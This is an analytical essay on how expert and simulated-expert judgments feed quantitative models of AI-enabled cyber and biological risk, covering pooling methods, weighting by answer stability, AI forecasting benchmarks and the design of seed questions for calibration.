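Analysts who build numerical models of AI risk usually pick a panel of experts by reputation and availability, then weight their judgments equally. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors to estimate the expected annual loss in dollars: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it, because an attack fails if any step fails.

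The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, mostly from past incidents. They had no data on how much AI would change the factors, so they approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had an established record or had taken part in similar studies, and nine agreed. The specialists estimated the value of each factor if a certain benchmark task were the hardest an AI system could solve and attackers had full use of that system. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each specialist made 50 estimates, then made them again after an online discussion. Superforecasters led the discussion, but only the specialists gave estimates.

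Collecting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so the human panel covered only one of the nine risk models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, a language model simulated five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

### From a ransom estimate to an annual loss

One factor in the ransomware model is the amount a victim pays. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which repeated the exercise with other language models, reports that the experts' briefing put this amount at $550,000 before AI. For each level of AI ability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true amount fell in that range.

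Suppose an expert's best guess is $600,000, and they are certain that the figure lies between $400,000 and $2 million. Murray and colleagues turn such answers into a PERT distribution, a version of the beta distribution stretched to fit any range. (For probabilities they use an ordinary beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1.) The mean of a PERT distribution is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

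which in this case is $800,000. The best guess is only 9% above the figure before AI, but the long upper tail makes the expected ransom 45% higher.

A computer then runs the model many times. In each run it picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that person's distributions and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the output is a linear pool with equal weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that drawing every factor from the same person preserves the correlations between their answers. For example, someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to raise ransoms.

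Because the factors multiply, equal weights can give one person most of the influence over the mean. Suppose eight experts think AI will multiply each of the four factors by 1.2, and a ninth thinks it will multiply each by 3. The eight expect losses of 2.1 times the baseline, and the ninth expects 81 times. The pooled mean is 10.8 times the baseline, with 83% of it coming from the ninth expert, while the median is 2.1 times. In the real study, the human panel's mean loss was above the middle half of the simulated losses. A few very high estimates or very long upper tails would produce that result.

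It would also be awkward to weight experts differently on different factors, for example by trusting criminologists on the number of attackers and programmers on malware, because the computer would have to draw each factor from a different person. In the invented panel, drawing the factors separately with equal weights lowers the mean from 10.8 to 3.8, even though the experts' answers are the same.

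Murray and colleagues found signs that some answers deserved less trust. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. It would be a poor basis for weights, because an expert with good reasons to disagree with the panel could rightly be confident. But following up on odd answers before pooling them takes little effort.

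The companion paper describes one check that resembles a seed question. The researchers gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging about that one reviewer, but nobody used such a test to weight the nine experts.

Estimates clearly depend on who sits on the panel. In the earlier study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two panels of specialists estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in developing malware with an AI system's help. Both started from a 25% chance without AI. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five levels of ability, with one panel consistently lower.

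### Two surprises about biological risk

Biologists and superforecasters agreed more closely in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' results were similar.

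Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken at face value, the participants' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times the headline figure. Since both groups made the same mistake about timing, no weighting of one against the other would have corrected it. Safeguards also mattered more than the choice of group. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

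A second study found an error in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use mid-2025 AI models. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues give the medians in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

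| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The result is also noisy, since the two percentages represent about five and four people.

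AI passed a written test much sooner than experts expected but was less useful in the laboratory than they had predicted. The choice of seed questions can therefore decide which side of the AI debate looks more skilled. Scoring panelists only on the test would have given more weight to people who expected rapid AI progress, while scoring them only on the laboratory trial would have favoured people who doubted that AI would help much.

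Parry and colleagues also tried something close to performance weighting. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and selected the best fifth, which included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. This group's median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The change is small relative to the panel's spread, as the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Because all 12 questions were about one trial, a person who expected novices to struggle would have done well on most of them.

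These forecasters answered after o3 had matched the virologists, yet their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline, rather than the 1.5% that panel had forecast for this case. This is only weak evidence, because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. But people may overestimate how much a test result will change their minds, or they may decide after AI passes a test that the test meant less than they had thought.

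### Language models as a panel

Simulated experts would make large risk models much cheaper. In Lorenz and Fritz's method, a language model plays five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each specialist gives an estimate and the reasons for it. Another instance of the model then summarizes the arguments without naming who made them, and the five specialists answer again. For most quantities, the final estimate is the mean or median of these new answers.

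The true values of most risk factors are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on benchmark results, which they could check. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. On three benchmarks, panels run on two leading models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply guessing the other systems' average. The correlation between estimates and actual results ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the estimates depended on knowledge about particular systems as well as patterns in the numbers.

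This is good evidence that language models can estimate test scores, but estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool is a different task. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases.

Comparisons with human panels gave mixed results. In the malware study, estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, far less than the two human panels differed from each other. On ice sheets, the simulated panels' medians for the rise in sea level by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. In the cyber-risk study by Murray and colleagues, simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied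 together to calculate total risk, the humans' estimates implied much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large.

Some of that gap may be an artefact of narrow ranges. For two of the nine attack types, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less costly. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to experts who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that lacked the baseline's long upper tail. Under the earlier formula, an expert who keeps the best guess of $600,000 but narrows the range to $500,000–$700,000 lowers the expected ransom from $800,000 to $600,000.

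A shared misreading caused another error. The ransomware briefing listed the $550,000 ransom and the 30% share of victims who pay. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000, instead of the ransom. Rewording the question brought GPT-5.1 within 6% of the human median. Reweighting the five experts would have helped only if the analyst had already known which one had read the question correctly.

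Five simulated experts also fall far short of providing five independent opinions. Before discussion, two personas played by the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona played by two different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points, so five personas from one model then carry hardly more information than one. Replacing the security specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the malware estimates by only 2 to 3 points. The argument over specialists and superforecasters therefore has little bearing on simulated panels, because the choice of language model matters more than the persona's job description.

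### Giving more weight to steady answers

Most of these methods weight simulated experts equally, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting them by how much their own answers vary. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the method estimates the probability that particular objections to it hold. Fifty simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answer for up to five rounds, seeing a summary of the previous round each time. The rounds stop early if the standard deviation of the experts' answers falls below 10 points. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that expert's answers across the rounds.

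Suppose one expert answers 70%, 70.5% and 71%, while another starts at 70%, reads a good counterargument, and moves to 50% and then 40%. The first expert's standard deviation is about a thirtieth of the second's, so the first gets about 97% of the weight. An expert who answers 50% every time would have a standard deviation of zero and, by the formula, unlimited weight. If the panel agrees in the first round, each expert has given only one answer, so there is no variation to measure.

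Steadiness could be informative if answers differed between rounds mostly because of random noise. This is plausible because Barrett and colleagues deliberately set the language model to give varied answers. But a few rounds are not enough to measure noise well. If two equally noisy experts each answer three times, there is a 40% chance that one gets at least twice the other's weight by luck, assuming independent, normally distributed answers. The rule also cannot detect a bias that an expert repeats in every round.

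Barrett and colleagues tested their panel on 100 Metaculus questions that opened after the language model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, but this does not show that the weights helped, because the comparison was not with an equal average of the same simulated experts. They also found that the panel tended to be wrong more often on questions where its members disagreed more (p = 0.053). This is a reason to be less confident about those questions, but it does not show whether the steadier experts on a given question are more accurate.

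The evidence on human forecasters only partially supports the rule of giving steadier experts more weight, since both small revisions and frequent ones were associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Those revisions mostly followed news, but there is no news between two rounds of a simulated panel. A simple, direct test would be to score each simulated expert on resolved questions and check whether the steady ones have smaller errors.

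### AI forecasters against superforecasters

AI systems can also forecast without playing a specialist. In October 2025, superforecasters still led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The best AI systems caught up during 2026. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports no significant difference between superforecasters and leading entries from Cassi AI (p = 0.41) and xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15), and considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The ten best bots in the Metaculus tournament also roughly equalled the professionals.

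Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the superforecasters answered questions from 2024, while the AI systems answered newer ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that superforecasters still ranked first on the leaderboard that excludes preliminary results. On questions from prediction markets, they led 80.3 to 75.8, which means their squared error was about a third lower.

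The objection about old questions is fair, and so is a related one about sample size. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring, found that the superforecasters' 57 market questions together count as much as their 521 questions generated from databases. Each market question therefore has about nine times the weight of a database question, so a few lucky or unlucky forecasts on market questions could noticeably change the human score. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would make the comparison more direct.

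Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench would still be little evidence that AI systems can forecast AI catastrophe. The benchmark draws its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. Superforecasters already had a record of success on this kind of question, and the same doubt remains about whether the skill carries over to AI catastrophe. AI forecasters also underestimated AI, as humans tend to, with a forecast of 5% for a Millennium Prize Problem. The results justify using AI forecasts for short-run inputs to a risk model, such as next year's number of reported ransomware attacks. In a pool, several personas or copies of one system should count as roughly one forecaster.

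### Designing seed questions for AI risk

In their 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues call for credibility weights that would reflect how much trust each forecaster has earned. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists scalable and calibrated expert judgment among its research priorities. Seed questions could serve both aims. They are better suited to the cyber-risk models than to a yes-or-no question about extinction, because most factors in those models are quantities for which the experts already give ranges. An analyst could convert those ranges into the quantiles that the classical model needs.

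The seeds should resemble the factors, and no single trend should settle most of the answers. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Subject | Possible seed | What drives the answer | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Injury crashes involving driverless cars next quarter | Size and quality of the fleets | Road-safety regulator |
| Misuse | Median ransom in last year's insurance claims | Victims' backups and criminals' tactics | Group of insurers |
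| Misuse | Share of employees who fall for a test phishing email | Staff training | Security company |
| Evaluations | Best AI score on an unpublished test next quarter | General AI progress | Testing organization |
| Evaluations | Share of novices who complete a laboratory task with AI | AI's practical usefulness | Research group running the trial |
| Policy | Companies that register under a new AI law by its deadline | Legal definitions and enforcement | Government agency |

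It matters who holds the answer to a seed question because the most relevant facts are often secret. Murray and colleagues note that criminals publish little about failed attacks and that victims often hide successful ones. Insurers, security companies and AI developers know more, and they could give an analyst a summary figure to keep sealed until the panel has answered. Experts who work for the organization that supplied the figure would have to skip that question. For simulated experts, the answer must also be absent from the language model's training data, or the question would test memory.

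Answers can come quickly. The laboratory trial's forecasters learned its results within about three months of their first survey, and questions about past facts, such as last year's ransoms, can be checked immediately.

The usual advice of 15 to 20 seeds assumes that they are independent. Suppose an analyst sorts the seeds into families that share a driver. Surprises within a family correlate at 0.5, and different families are unrelated. The formula for averaging correlated errors gives the number of independent seeds to which each design is equivalent. (This is a stricter count than Calleo's cap for the calibration score.)

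| Design | Total seeds | Equivalent independent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 families of 5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 4 families of 25 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 10 families of 2 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 10 families of 3 | 30 | 15 |

Four families of questions, one each for incidents, misuse, evaluations and policy, would therefore be too few, however many questions each contained. The analyst would have to divide the subjects further, for example by separating ransomware from phishing and American law from European law. Ten unrelated drivers may be hard to find if AI progress affects most of them.

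Thirty seed questions would add a tolerable amount of work. An expert on the ransomware model already gives 400 numbers, four for each of 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Answering the seed questions once in the same format would add 120.

The resulting weights are easy to add to the simulation, which only has to sample some experts more often than others. They could change the estimate a lot. In the invented panel of nine, halving the weight of the person who expects an 81-fold rise lowers the mean from 10.8 times the baseline to 6.7, and doubling it raises the mean to 17.9. The classical model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people, so the same nine sets of answers could produce an estimate anywhere from 2.1 to 81 times the baseline, depending on who did best on the seed questions.
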